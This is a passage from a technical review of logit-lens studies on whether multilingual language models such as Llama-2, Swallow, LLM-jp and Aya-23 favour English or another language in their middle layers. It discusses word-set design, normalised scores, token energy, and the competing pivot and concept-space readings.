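How strict the rule is again depends on which short tokens count. One of the paper's diagrams pairs "book" with "lemon", whose Italian names are *libro* and *limone*. Both begin with "li", so the pair would break the rule if a two-letter token counted as a starting token. The diagram may be only an illustration, but it shows why a description of a word set should give the minimum token length that counts as an overlap.

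The rule also doesn't check for overlap with the rest of the vocabulary. *Commerce* belongs to the French set for "shop" and overlaps with neither "shop" nor "store", so it passes. But it is also an English word, and a model could plausibly predict it when the subject is shops. Unlike *pain*, it has a related meaning in both languages, so the prompt doesn't resolve the ambiguity.

### Keeping words that overlap

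Bayazit and colleagues returned to sums over Start(*w*) in 2026 but kept words that share a beginning with English. This avoids the unusual selection of French words that the 2024 filter left, and it makes the lists more alike across languages and closer to ordinary text.

A token's spelling can be mistaken for evidence of English in the model's hidden states. In the "photo" example, English scores at least 0.9 even at the last layer when the model is about to write *photographier*. At a middle layer, the same score could come from a state that favours the English word, the French word or neither.

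The effect varies by language. Of the nine languages in the translation task, Spanish, French, Finnish, Indonesian and Turkish use the Latin alphabet, so their words can share letters with English words, unlike those in Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Chinese. If English appears more strongly in French prompts than in Hindi ones, the alphabet may explain part of the difference.

Related languages also share starting tokens. "Flower" is *flor* in Spanish, Portuguese and Galician, and *fleur* in French. If these four languages and English are the candidates and the lens gives 0.9 to "fl", all five score at least 0.9. The scores then add up to at least 4.5, but they couldn't exceed 1 if each token belonged to only one language.

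Researchers can reduce the problem of shared tokens without dropping the affected words. They can compute the scores both for all the words and for only those with no overlap, and see whether the English share changes. They can also remove a shared token from both sets and count only the tokens unique to each language, though this leaves nothing to count when the shared token is the only likely first token.

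### Raw and normalised scores

The scores for the candidate languages generally don't add up to one, even when no tokens overlap, because the lens also gives probability to the rest of the vocabulary. Wendler and colleagues point this out and report the raw scores. Bayazit and colleagues also use raw scores for their curves, but for several summary measures they divide each score by the total for all candidate languages:

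$$q(\ell) = \frac{s(\ell)}{\sum_{\ell'} s(\ell')}$$

Here *s* is the raw score and *q* is the normalised score, which adds up to one across languages. It makes prompts and layers easier to compare, but it discards the total. If English scores 0.02 and Chinese 0.005, normalisation turns them into 80% English and 20% Chinese. The total is 0.025, so 97.5% of the lens probability lies on tokens that begin neither answer. Very different hidden states can give the same result:

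| Lens output | English score | Chinese score | Remaining probability | Normalised English score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated on the answer | 0.76 | 0.19 | 0.05 | 80% |
| Mostly on other tokens | 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.975 | 80% |
| Equal for all 32,000 tokens | 0.00025 | 0.00006 | 0.9997 | 80% |

In the last row the lens doesn't favour any token, so the row contains no evidence about language. English still gets 80%, because "flower" has eight starting tokens and 花 has two. A normalised score can therefore show strong English dominance at a layer where the lens output is close to noise, while the raw scores in the same row are too small to suggest that either language dominates. The bias favours languages with many short prefixes or synonyms for the words being tested.

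Some summary measures hide the total even without normalisation. Bayazit and colleagues define a pivot as a case where the language with the highest score differs from the language of the task. This depends only on which score is highest, so a lead of 0.02 over 0.005 counts as much as a lead of 0.76 over 0.19. Their charts partly make up for this by also showing the entropy of the lens output over the whole vocabulary, which measures how widely the probability is spread. When that entropy is high, even a clear lead for one language deserves little weight.

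Shared starting tokens distort normalised scores in the opposite direction. In the "fl" example, five languages have equal scores, so each gets 20% if no other token adds to their scores. The result looks like a mixture of five languages, even if the model is certain to write *flor*.

### Checks for a new word set

A researcher who wants to build a word set for another model can use the following checklist:

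- Choose the candidate languages before the words. Include languages that share a script or much of their vocabulary with the target language, especially if the model's training text contains them.
- Build Start(*w*) separately for each tokenizer, with leading spaces, capital letters and bytes where they apply.
- Compare the starting tokens for every pair of candidate languages, and state the shortest token that counts as an overlap.
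- Keep overlapping words in a separate list and report their results separately.
- Collect synonyms and spelling variants, such as traditional Chinese forms, with equal care in every language. Read the model's final answers to find any that the list lacks.
- Report how many tokens each word has and how many starting tokens each set has. Repeat the main comparison with words of equal length.
- Score each prompt with the starting tokens of unrelated words as well. If the tokens for "fish" score almost as high as those for "flower", the signal comes from "f" and not from the answer.
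- Show the raw scores and the remaining probability beside every normalised score, and decide in advance how small a total is too small to interpret.

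## What the probe found in Llama-2, and two readings of it

Wendler and colleagues applied their probe to Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), usually written 7B, 13B and 70B. *MEXA* (2024) reproduces the language shares that Llama-2's makers disclosed: 89.7% of the training text is English, and 8.38%, which is partly program code, has no identified language. English therefore makes up about 98% of the text whose language is known. The Chinese share is small but still amounts to about 2.6 billion of the two trillion tokens.

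### English first, then the target language

In the translation and cloze tasks, the average language scores followed the same pattern in all three models. Neither the Chinese word nor its English equivalent had noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. Around the middle, the English score rose sharply and then declined. The Chinese score grew slowly, overtook the English one and jumped in the last five layers. For the prompt that ends with *fleur*, the lens gave "flower" in the middle layers of the 7B model and 花 at the end.

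The order was the same when the target language was German, French or Russian. When the model translated between two languages other than English, the source-language word had a probability of zero at every layer, so the middle states don't just repeat the word the model most recently read.

The two scores cover only the tokens that begin the two answers. To describe the rest of the vocabulary, Wendler and colleagues also computed the entropy of the lens output:

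$$H = -\sum_t P(t) \log_2 P(t)$$

An entropy of *n* bits means that the probability is spread as widely as it would be over 2ⁿ equally likely tokens. The maximum for Llama-2's 32,000 tokens is about 15 bits. In the 70B model, translation into Chinese went through three phases:

| Layers | Entropy | Language with the higher score |
|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | About 14 bits | Neither |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | English |
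| 71–80 | Low | Chinese |

An entropy of 14 bits corresponds to some 16,000 equally likely tokens, so the lens output in layers 1 to 40 contains almost no information about the answer. In layers 41 to 70, the entropy corresponds to only two to four equally likely tokens. English leads in these layers with a large share of the probability, so its lead does not come from normalising two tiny scores.

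The layer boundaries are approximate. Co-author Robert West said in *Does Artificial Intelligence work in English?*, an ETH Board news article about the study, that Chinese was more likely than English only in the last four to five layers, about half the length of the final phase in the table. The curves are also averages over many prompts, so a gradual crossover could come from sudden switches at different layers for different words.

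To see individual prompts, Wendler and colleagues drew a two-dimensional map of hidden states and tokens for German-to-Chinese translation in the 70B model. They defined the distance between a state *h* and a token *t* as

$$d(h, t) = -\log P(t \mid h)$$

so that a token lies close to a state if the lens gives it a high probability. A standard algorithm then arranged the points on a plane with as little distortion of these distances as possible. The English answers formed one cluster and the Chinese answers another. The path of a prompt through the 80 layers passed through the English cluster before it reached the Chinese one.

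The clusters suggest that a state favouring "flower" also gives extra probability to the English answers of other prompts. Part of the measured English probability would then reflect a general tilt toward English vocabulary, as well as a preference for the correct word. The tilt may come from the model, or from a bias of the lens like the one Belrose and colleagues measured in other models. The map can't show which, because its distances are computed from the same lens probabilities as the curves.

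### Repetition, Estonian and Mistral

The only exception to the pattern in the main experiments came when Llama-2 repeated a Chinese word. The Chinese score then rose together with the English one, or faster. When the model repeated German, French or Russian words, English still came first, but its lead was smaller than in the other tasks and the target language rose earlier.

Wendler and colleagues suggest that tokenisation may be the reason. All the Chinese target words are single tokens, while about half of the French and German words and most of the Russian ones are not. They argue that the detour through English seems weaker where a language has its own token for a word, and that the lack of a token forces the hidden states through a region of meanings that leans toward English.

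This explanation is incomplete at best. The Chinese words in the translation and cloze tasks are also single tokens, yet English clearly leads in those tasks. Having a token for the whole word might help only when the word is already in the prompt and the model can copy it. The four languages also differ in script and in their similarity to English, so a comparison between them can't isolate the effect of tokenisation.

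The Estonian results fit poorly with the explanation that missing tokens cause the detour. Of the 99 Estonian words that Wendler and colleagues tried on the 7B model, only one was a single token, so Estonian repetition should show a long English phase. Instead, the Estonian score exceeded the English one by the intermediate layers, and of all the languages Estonian behaved most like Chinese. Perhaps a model that has learned little about a word copies its pieces without using its meaning, in which case we wouldn't expect the English word to appear. A repetition task with invented words, which have no English translation, would show what copying looks like without meaning.

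Estonian translation followed the usual order, with English in the middle layers and Estonian in the final ones, but the model produced the correct answer much less often than in the other languages. On the cloze task, the final probability of success was 0%, but the Estonian score was slightly above zero in the intermediate layers, where the lens output was English. Some of the English words in those layers may reflect correct answers that the model then failed to put into Estonian.

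Wendler and colleagues also ran the three tasks in Chinese on Mistral-7B, which is outside the Llama family. The results agreed with those for Llama-2, which the researchers took as a sign that the findings are universal. One more model of similar size is weak evidence for that claim. It makes the findings less likely to be an accident of Llama-2's training, but only a comparison of models trained on different mixtures of languages can show whether the English in the training text is the cause.

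*Lost in Multilinguality* (2025) supports the Llama-2 result with a different kind of prompt and a different way of assigning languages. It used factual questions and, at each layer, passed the ten most probable tokens to an automatic language classifier. With Chinese questions, English dominated the middle and upper layers of Llama-2. The percentages are less reliable than scores for known words because the classifier labels isolated tokens, many of which belong to several languages. But the method doesn't depend on the 2024 word list, so the agreement makes it less likely that the choice of words produced the English phase.

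### Token energy

The lens shows which word a hidden state favours, but not how much of the state contributes to choosing a word. The rest of the state can hold other information, such as the context and the language of the answer.

If part of the state is perpendicular to every row of the unembedding matrix (the token vectors), that part adds nothing to any logit, and the lens can't detect it. Later layers can still read it and use it to compute the answer. Wendler and colleagues therefore introduced token energy, a measure of how closely a hidden state lines up with the token vectors in general:

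$$E(h)^2 = \frac{\frac{1}{v}\,\lVert \hat{U}h \rVert^2 / \lVert h \rVert^2}{\frac{1}{v^2}\,\lVert \hat{U}\hat{U}^{\top} \rVert_F^2}$$

Here *v* is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and *Û* is the unembedding matrix with each row scaled to length 1. The numerator is the average squared cosine between the hidden state and the token vectors. The cosine between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. The denominator is the average squared cosine between token vectors over all pairs, including each vector with itself. A typical token vector thus has an energy of about 1, or 100%, and a state perpendicular to all of them has an energy of 0.

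For example, suppose the vocabulary has two tokens, with the perpendicular vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the hidden state is (0.2, 0.1, √0.95). The hidden state has length 1 because the squares of its entries, 0.04, 0.01 and 0.95, sum to 1.

- The cosines with the two tokens are 0.2 and 0.1. Their squares average (0.04 + 0.01) / 2 = 0.025.
- The token vectors form four ordered pairs, with cosines 1, 0, 0 and 1. Their squares average 0.5.
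- The squared energy is 0.025 / 0.5 = 0.05, and the energy is √0.05, or about 0.22.

The lens ranks the first token higher because 0.2 is larger than 0.1. But 95% of the state's squared length lies in the third direction, where neither token vector has a component, so the lens can't detect anything the model stores there.

Energy does not measure how strongly the lens prefers one token. The table below compares four states of length 1 in the same example. The probabilities are computed after normalisation, which here stretches each state to length √3.

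| Hidden state | Token energy | Lens probability of the first token |
|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.1, √0.95) | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.85 |
| (√0.5, √0.5, 0) | 1 | 0.50 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0.50 |

The last two states give the same even split, although one lies entirely within the space of the token vectors and the other entirely outside it.

When the 70B model translated into Chinese, the energy stayed at around 20% until about layer 70, then rose to 30% just as the lens output switched from English to Chinese. These figures are values of *E*, so their squares are 0.04 and 0.09. Even at the end, when the model is about to write a Chinese word, its hidden state is far from a copy of that word's vector.

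Llama-2's token vectors span all 8,192 dimensions, so every direction in the hidden state has some effect on the logits, unlike in the small example, where one direction has none. An energy of 20% therefore doesn't mean that only 20% of the state affects the lens output. But the effect is very uneven across directions. Wendler and colleagues found that a quarter of the principal directions (the perpendicular directions along which the token vectors vary most) account for half of the vectors' total variance, and 54% account for 80%. The remaining directions can hold a lot of information that hardly changes the lens output.

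The lens can give a word a probability close to 1 even when the energy is so low, because a logit depends on the lengths of the vectors as well as the cosine between them. If we ignore the learned rescaling, normalisation gives each hidden state in the 70B model a length of √8192, or about 90.5. The token vectors have an average length of 1.52, so a logit is about 138 times the cosine. If a state has a cosine of 0.1 with one token and 0 with all the others, that token's logit is about 14 and its probability is about 97%, even in a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

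The lengths also help explain why the energy stayed roughly flat through the first 70 layers while the entropy fell from 14 bits to 1 or 2. The energy is an average over the whole vocabulary, so it barely changes when a state turns toward a few particular tokens, but the softmax changes a lot. The sharp change at the middle of the network is therefore in which tokens the state lines up with, while its overall alignment with tokens stays about the same.

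### English words or English-leaning concepts

A simple interpretation of the English phase, the pivot reading, is that Llama-2 converts *fleur* into the English word "flower" by the middle layers and then into 花 in the later layers. If so, the model does internally what researchers had done explicitly when they translated a question into English before giving it to a model.

Wendler and colleagues prefer the concept-space reading, in which the middle layers represent the meaning of a flower but not a word in any particular language. This representation resembles the token vectors of all the words that can express the meaning, including synonyms and translations. The English words lie nearest because the model was trained on so much English, so the lens returns "flower". They write that English could still count as a pivot, but in a "semantic, rather than a purely lexical, sense".

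They connect this reading to the three phases. In layers 1 to 40, the model combines tokens into words and larger units of meaning and isn't yet predicting the next token. In layers 41 to 70, it works with concepts, and the hidden state also carries the context and the target language, which would keep the token energy low. In layers 71 to 80, it chooses a word in the target language and discards information it no longer needs, so the energy rises.

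Wendler and colleagues illustrate the idea with a sketch of a sphere whose three axes represent language, the concept of sweetness and everything else. Adding numbers to the sketch shows how a state with no language in it can look English. Let "sweet" have the vector (−0.6, 0.8, 0) and 甜, the Chinese word for "sweet", the vector (0.8, 0.6, 0). The first entry is negative for English and positive for Chinese. The second entry measures the concept and is larger for the English word. The table compares a state that contains only the concept and some context with one that contains the English word and some context.

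| Content of the hidden state | Coordinates | Cosine with "sweet" | Cosine with 甜 | Token energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept and context | (0, 0.3, 0.954) | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| English word and context | (−0.144, 0.192, 0.971) | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |

The concept state has a language coordinate of zero, and its cosines with the two words differ by only 0.06. With the vector lengths of the 70B model, that difference makes "sweet" nearly 4,000 times as probable as 甜. The lens would give English more than 99.9% in both rows, so a curve with English near the top can come from a state that holds an English word or from one that holds a concept slightly nearer to English than to Chinese.

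The other observations don't separate the readings cleanly either:

| Observation in Llama-2 | Pivot reading | Concept-space reading |
|---|---|---|
| English leads in the middle layers | Predicted | Predicted, if English token vectors lie nearest to the concept |
| The source-language word never appears in translation | Predicted | Possible, if English lies clearly nearer |
| The Chinese score grows slowly while English leads | Possible, if translation from English is gradual | Predicted, if the state moves gradually toward Chinese |
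| Token energy is low while English leads | Possible, if the state also carries other information | Predicted |
| Token energy rises when Chinese takes over | Possible, if the model drops that other information | Predicted |
| Chinese rises with English in repetition | Needs a separate route for copying | Needs a separate route for copying |

The energy measurements are the main evidence that Wendler and colleagues offer for a concept space, and they fit it well. A hidden state that was just an English word's vector would have an energy of about 100%, so the measured 20% rules out the crudest version of the pivot reading, but the state could still hold an English word along with a lot of other information. If a state combines a typical token vector with a component orthogonal to every token vector, its energy equals its cosine with that token. At an energy of 20%, the cosine would be 0.2,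 which is more than enough for the lens to return the word with near certainty.

The absolute level of the energy means little, since it is only 30% even in the final layers, where the model must commit to a Chinese word. The remaining evidence is the difference between that 30% and the 20% in the English phase, which suggests that the English phase is not just an ordinary output state with an English word in place of a Chinese one. It would help to measure the energy in the last layers when Llama-2 answers in English. If it were also about 30%, the states in layers 41 to 70 would differ from those that precede an actual English answer. Even then, both readings allow for lower energy in the middle layers, because those layers have to carry the target language and the context forward and the last layer doesn't.

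English words with two meanings offer a better test. The French *rive* means the bank of a river, and its Chinese translation is 岸. If the model translated through the English word "bank" alone, it would sometimes answer 银行, the word for a financial bank. On the concept-space reading, the two meanings stay separate, so this error should be rare. Frequent errors would be strong evidence for the pivot reading, but their absence would rule out only a pivot that carries no context. Wendler and colleagues mention such words as a promising subject for later work but do not run this kind of test.

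In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar object to the concept-space reading. They take it to mean that the space is universal, so that "cat" and its Dutch equivalent *kat* have the same representation. In their experiments, they added a vector for a topic, such as animals, to a model's hidden states as it wrote. Vectors computed from English sentences worked best, even when the model was writing in another language. They argue that if the space were universal, vectors from every language would work equally well.

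The objection counts against the claim that the concept space is equally close to all languages, but Wendler and colleagues made a weaker claim. A concept space closer to English than to other languages could also give vectors from English text an advantage. The advantage might also have a simpler cause, since a model trained mostly on English may represent English sentences more accurately, so the vectors computed from them contain less noise.

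Schut and colleagues suggest that both sides could be right, because a model may encode a concept in a form common to all languages and yet not use that form when it generates text. The tasks also differ, since the 2024 prompts call for one particular token while open-ended writing allows many continuations. Either suggestion could explain why two methods lead to different conclusions about the same kind of model, but not why English leads in the 2024 curves.

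Later papers cite the 2024 study for both readings. *LinguaMap* (2026) presents it as confirmation that models like Llama-2 "implicitly reason in intermediate English-based latent spaces". *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* (2025) lists it among work supporting a language-agnostic view. *Lost in Multilinguality* cites it for the claim that Llama-2 models "think in English", but concludes from its own results that multilingual models have a concept space not necessarily aligned with any single language. It bases this conclusion partly on the finding that a given model's mixture of decoded languages was similar whatever the language of the question. A model that translated every question into English would also produce a similar mixture each time, so this finding fits the pivot reading too.

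The disagreement was still open in September 2026, when *Separating Syntax from Language* reviewed evidence both for English as an intermediate space and for shared representations that do not depend on English. Some of the disagreement is about wording, because "English-centric" can describe a space of English words or a space of concepts near English words, and citations rarely specify which.

### What a high English score supports

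Suppose that, for a French-to-Chinese prompt, the lens gives "flower" a probability of 0.9 after layer 55. Then the English word can be read out of the hidden state with the model's own unembedding matrix. The model has also largely identified the answer's meaning by then, and that information has reached the last position of the prompt. The lens has no access to the word list and no training of its own, so if it gives "flower" for one prompt and "mountain" for another, the difference must come from the hidden states.

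It doesn't follow that the model translated *fleur* into English. Translation would be a step in the computation that turns a French word into an English one. The lens gives information only about the state after each layer, not about how the layers produced it. In the "sweet" example, the concept state yields the English word even though English played no part in constructing that state.

The lens output also doesn't show that later layers use the word. In normal operation, the model does not choose a token after layer 55. The researcher computes the lens output separately, and layer 56 receives the full vector of 8,192 numbers. Layer 56 might use the part of the vector that overlaps with "flower", or other parts that barely affect the lens output. In the second case, removing the overlap with "flower" would not change the Chinese answer. Dumas and colleagues note that logit lens analyses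 are not causal, and they copied hidden states between prompts to test what the model uses. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) likewise calls its own lens results "suggestive rather than causal evidence".

A low Chinese score doesn't prove that the Chinese word is missing from the state. The softmax divides probability among all tokens, so 甜 in the example has a probability below 0.1% even though the concept state has a substantial cosine with it. Reporting the Chinese word's logit or rank would help show whether it is present. If 甜 ranked second out of 32,000 tokens, the state would contain a good deal of information about the Chinese answer despite the low score. The same caution applies to both scores in layers 1 to 40.

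The score also provides no direct evidence of cultural bias. In the ETH Board article, West warned of a "monoculture" in which nuances that English can't express disappear, referring to the practice of translating text into English for a model and translating the result back. That practice replaces the original with an English sentence, whereas a hidden state that leans toward English may still preserve the nuance. Wendler and colleagues suggest testing this with experiments modelled on psycholinguistics, which has found that the same concept can carry different emotional values in different languages. A researcher could ask a model about such a concept in each language and check whether its answers follow the values of that language or those of English.

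## Models trained on other mixtures of languages

If Llama-2's English phase comes from its training text, a model trained on large amounts of Japanese should show Japanese in its middle layers, at least when it answers in Japanese. In August 2024, Zhong and colleagues tested this prediction by comparing three models, each with 13 billion parameters and 40 layers: Llama-2, Swallow and LLM-jp. A group at the Tokyo Institute of Technology built Swallow by training Llama-2 further on mostly Japanese text. A Japanese research collaboration trained LLM-jp from scratch on equal amounts of English and Japanese.

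| Model | English | Japanese | Other | Training tokens | Vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 89.7% | 0.1% | 10.2% | 2,000 billion | 32,000 |
| Swallow (further training only) | 10% | 90% | 0% | 100 billion | 43,176 |
| LLM-jp-v2.0 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 300 billion | 96,867 |

Japanese makes up only about 4% of Swallow's total training text, less than its row suggests, because Swallow started from Llama-2, which had already been trained on about 1,800 billion English tokens. LLM-jp was trained on much less text in total but on more Japanese, about 150 billion tokens compared with Swallow's 92 billion.

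### Japanese, French and Chinese answers

When the answer was Japanese, English was the most probable language in Llama-2's middle layers in all three tasks: translation from French, repetition and cloze. In Swallow, Japanese had a noticeable probability in the middle layers alongside English. In LLM-jp, Japanese almost entirely replaced English in the middle layers during repetition and cloze. Zhong and colleagues do not claim this for translation from French, although LLM-jp's lens output was mostly Japanese for a prompt with the French word *musique* ("music").

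They then ran the tasks with French and Chinese answers to see which of the two main languages would appear instead. Neither French nor Chinese has a listed share in LLM-jp's training text or in Swallow's further training.

| Language of the answer | Llama-2 | Swallow | LLM-jp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | English | English and Japanese | Mostly Japanese |
| French | English | Both, with English higher | English above Japanese |
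| Chinese | English | Both, with English higher | Japanese well above English |

Zhong and colleagues conclude that LLM-jp uses whichever of its two main languages is closer to the language of the answer as its pivot. The model's results don't fit the idea that each model has one fixed pivot language.

Shared spelling could explain part of this preference. In the word set for "principle", French *principe* shares its first seven letters with the English word, just as 原則 and 原则 share a character. A hidden state that favours the beginning of the French answer may therefore also raise the English score, but it can't raise the Japanese score this way. Whole-word scoring reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the shared beginning still counts toward both products. Repeating the comparison with sets such as 準備 and 准备 ("preparation"), which share no characters, would show how much of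 the preference remains.

In one exception, Japanese was more probable in Swallow's middle layers when the model translated from Chinese into French than from French into Chinese. Zhong and colleagues suggested that Swallow's training text might contain French–Chinese word pairs, but acknowledged that this would be hard to verify.

A later paper by Zhong, Cheng and colleagues, *What Language Do Japanese-specialized Large Language Models Think in?* (March 2025), offers a simpler explanation. It varied the source and target languages separately. With English as the source, Japanese became more probable as the target changed from English to French to Chinese to Japanese. With Japanese as the target, changing the source in the same order had a similar effect. A Chinese-to-French prompt therefore combines a source that favours Japanese with a target that favours English. If the source has the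 stronger influence in Swallow, that would explain the exception without any special word pairs, though it's not clear why the target should matter more in LLM-jp.

### Chinese, French and Arabic models

Zhong and colleagues' extended study, published in July 2025, covers eight models besides Llama-2, two for each of four languages. In each pair, one is an English-centred model that was trained further on the new language, and the other was trained from scratch on a mixture of languages.

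| Language | Further training of an English-centred model | Training from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | Swallow 13B: 90% Japanese, 10% English | LLM-jp-3 13B: 48.6% Japanese, 45.8% English |
| Chinese | ChineseLLaMA2 13B: 100% Chinese | Baichuan2 13B: shares undisclosed |
| French | Claire-Mistral 7B: 100% French | Lucie 7B: 32.1% French, 33.3% English |
| Arabic | SambaLingo 7B: 75% Arabic, 25% English | Jais 6.7B: 29.4% Arabic, 59.0% English |

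On cloze prompts in their own language, the models with further training showed the new language in early layers, but English was still stronger in most of them. The models trained from scratch favoured their own language from early layers on and showed little English. Lucie was the one exception, probably because French and English words overlap.

Jais doesn't fit easily with the view that the largest language in the training text dominates the middle layers. It had twice as much English as Arabic, yet Zhong and colleagues don't list it as an exception to the pattern. The language a model learns first may matter more than the final percentages, because a model that starts with English may keep its English-leaning middle layers and learn to produce the new language from them. The percentages also don't show the amount of text. Claire-Mistral's middle layers gave French a low probability in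 every translation setting, although its further training was 100% French, but that text could still be little compared with what Mistral had learned from before.

According to the extended study, when the models trained from scratch translate, a main language close to the source peaks first, then one close to the target, and finally the target language itself. For a French-to-Chinese prompt in LLM-jp-3, the order would be English, Japanese, Chinese. Baichuan2 showed a similar sequence. These results are averages, like the Llama-2 curves, so individual words may skip stages.

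### The Japanese school year

Most of the target words mean the same thing in every country. To test whether models that use English in their middle layers also give American answers there, Zhong and colleagues asked the three 13B models, in Japanese, which month the new school term starts in Japan. The correct answer is April, 四月 ("fourth month"). The prompt already supplies 月 ("month"), so the models only need to produce 四 ("four"). The table shows the most probable token at every second layer, based on results Zhong and colleagues published in March 2025.

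| Layer | Llama-2 | Swallow | LLM-jp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | month | school | 1 |
| 22 | school | school | 八 (eight) |
| 24 | school | 学期 (term) | 八 |
| 26 | September | September | 月 (month) |
| 28 | September | 学期 | 月 |
| 30 | September | 学期 | 始 (begin) |
| 32 | April | 学期 | 始 |
| 34 | April | April | 四月 (April) |
| 36 | nine | 九 (nine) | 始 |
| 38 | 四 (four) | 四 | 4 |
| Output | 四 | 四 | 四月 |

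School typically starts in September in the United States, and Llama-2 gives that answer when asked about American schools. Zhong and colleagues therefore interpret the September tokens as an American answer that later layers correct once the output turns Japanese. But Llama-2's lens output changes from "September" to the correct "April" while it is still in English, so a token's language doesn't determine which country's answer it represents.

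Swallow also returns September at layer 26, although Zhong and colleagues mention only the "nine" at layer 36. LLM-jp returns neither September nor "nine". Zhong and colleagues attribute LLM-jp's early "eight" to disorder in the layers before the answer stabilizes, but similar disorder could explain some of the wrong answers in the other two models.

One question with one correct answer is too little evidence for a general claim about culture. The table also gives only the top token, so April could have been a close second at layers where September led. Asking Llama-2 the same question in English would be a useful control. If September still appeared before April, the cause would be weak knowledge about Japanese schools, not an intermediate step in another language.

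The extended study replaced this test with 49 questions about facts that differ between countries, such as the highest mountain. Zhong and colleagues asked a model about the United States in English and about Japan in Japanese, and recorded its two answers. They then asked about "our country" in Japanese and tracked the probabilities of both answers through the layers. In Llama-2, the American answer was more probable through most of the middle layers, and the Japanese answer became more probable near the end. In the two Japanese models, the Japanese answer became more probable much earlier. When the question was in English, the American answer was more probable in all three models.

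This design still combines language with culture, because the American answer is always in English and the Japanese answer is always in Japanese. If a middle layer of Llama-2 represented the Japanese answer in English, as "Fuji", neither score would count it. Scoring each answer in both languages would distinguish an American answer from a Japanese answer expressed in English.

### Aya-23 and newer models

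Most of these models have one or two main languages. Cohere's Aya-23 supports 23, and Cohere describes its pretraining text as balanced but has not published it. In *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?*, Trinley, Nakai and colleagues (2025) compared the 8B version of Aya-23 with Llama 3.1-8B, whose training text was about 8% multilingual, and with Chinese-LLaMA-2-7B, a Llama-2 model trained further on Chinese. They used the word set of Dumas and colleagues, with synonyms, in 13 languages: Chinese, Dutch, English, Estonian, Finnish, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Russian and Spanish. Each translation prompt had five worked examples.

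When Aya-23 translated from English to Chinese, several languages appeared in layers 20 to 27, including Japanese, but English still had the highest probability. Llama 3.1 showed little besides English until the final layers, where Chinese appeared. In Chinese-LLaMA-2, Chinese had the highest probability through most of the layers. Trinley and colleagues concluded that the results only partly support their hypothesis that Aya-23 uses several languages at once instead of a single pivot.

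The source language in these examples is English, so some of the English could come from the prompt. The Japanese signal is also uncertain because, as Trinley and colleagues acknowledge, some overlap between Japanese and Chinese tokens probably remains in the word set. For example, the Chinese and Japanese words for "heart", 心脏 and 心臓, share their first character.

To reduce false matches, they also applied a threshold of 0.1, which limits how many languages can appear. If it applies to each language's score and no tokens overlap, a model that gives English 0.85 leaves room for only one other language to pass, while a model that gives English 0.4 leaves room for up to six. A second language at 0.08 is excluded in either case. The contrast between "one pivot" and "several languages" may therefore partly reflect how strongly a model favours its top answer. Repeating the analysis with thresholds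 of 0.01 and 0.05 would show how stable the contrast is.

Trinley and colleagues compared the models statistically by measuring the area under each language's probability curve across 54 translation tasks. They report significant differences between Aya-23 and Llama 3.1 in eight of the 13 languages, but name only seven: German, Russian, Chinese, Spanish, Japanese, Korean and Italian. Llama 3.1 doesn't officially support Russian, Chinese, Japanese or Korean. If the area includes the final layers, a model that often fails to produce the Korean answer will have a smaller Korean area, whatever its middle layers contain. The same problem affects their finding that the target language influences the curves more than the source language, since a successful translation has to end in the target language. Measuring the area only over the layers before the final answer emerges would test the hypothesis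 more directly.

The result for Chinese-LLaMA-2 also differs from the general pattern in the extended study by Zhong and colleagues, where most models with further training still leaned toward English. Trinley and colleagues tested a smaller Chinese model that had additional training on instructions. They also summed scores over synonyms, while Zhong and colleagues scored one whole word.

With a similar word probe, Bayazit and colleagues found that English competed most strongly with the target language in Llama-2, less in Aya-23 and least in Apertus. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* provides only indirect evidence about Qwen-3, a newer model from the Chinese company Alibaba, because the paper's lens test used the first token of the model's written reasoning instead of a known answer word. On science questions in English, Qwen-3 shifted to English at earlier layers than a reasoning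 model from the Swallow series. The comparison classified tokens only as English or non-English because it couldn't reliably separate Japanese from Chinese.

### Training data or vocabulary

Zhong and colleagues conclude from the three 13B models that the language of the training text largely determines the language in the middle layers. Their results fit this conclusion, but the models with more Japanese text also had larger vocabularies. Either difference could raise the Japanese score.

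Fujii, Nakamura and colleagues (2024) describe in *Continual Pre-Training for Cross-Lingual LLM Adaptation* how they built Swallow by training Llama-2 further. Llama-2 has no token for some Japanese characters, such as 猫 ("cat"), and has to spell them in bytes. The team added 11,176 Japanese characters, words and word pieces to the vocabulary. Each new token's vector started as the average of the vectors of its old pieces, and the further training then adjusted it.

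A new token can change the lens output even if the hidden state stays the same. Suppose a state gives "cat" a logit of 10 and the first byte of 猫 a logit of 5, and all other tokens are negligible. Now add a token for 猫 that has a logit of 11 for the same state:

| Vocabulary | "cat" | First byte of 猫 | 猫 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a token for 猫 | 99.3% | 0.7% | – |
| With a token for 猫 | 26.8% | 0.2% | 73.0% |

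The middle layer now looks Japanese, although it hasn't changed. In a real model, training changes the hidden states and the token vectors together, so the example shows only that a larger Japanese vocabulary could have produced the observed difference.

Zhong and colleagues used Swallow to test how the lens output turns from English to Japanese, because Llama-2's tokenizer splits many Japanese characters into bytes. They took 30 English–Japanese word pairs with a single token for each word, subtracted the hidden state after layer 26 from the one after layer 40, and averaged the differences. Adding this average to a layer-26 state changed the top tokens from English to Japanese. This suggests that the layer-26 state already identifies the Japanese word, although the lens decodes it as English, and that many words share the shift between the two. They don't report a success rate or a test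 on words outside the 30 pairs, and the effect would be less clear in a model whose vocabulary lacks the Japanese words.

Separating the effects of training data and vocabulary requires models that differ in only one of them. Fujii and colleagues trained both Swallow and a version with the same further training but Llama-2's original vocabulary. The middle layers of this second version should look like Swallow's if training data is the main cause, or like Llama-2's if vocabulary is. The fairest comparison would use Japanese words that both tokenizers split in the same way, so that the number of tokens per word doesn't affect the scores.

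The pair isn't perfectly matched, because the added tokens let the same number of training tokens cover up to 78% more Japanese text. A stronger Japanese signal in Swallow could come partly from this extra data. Similar results in the two versions would be evidence against vocabulary as the main cause.

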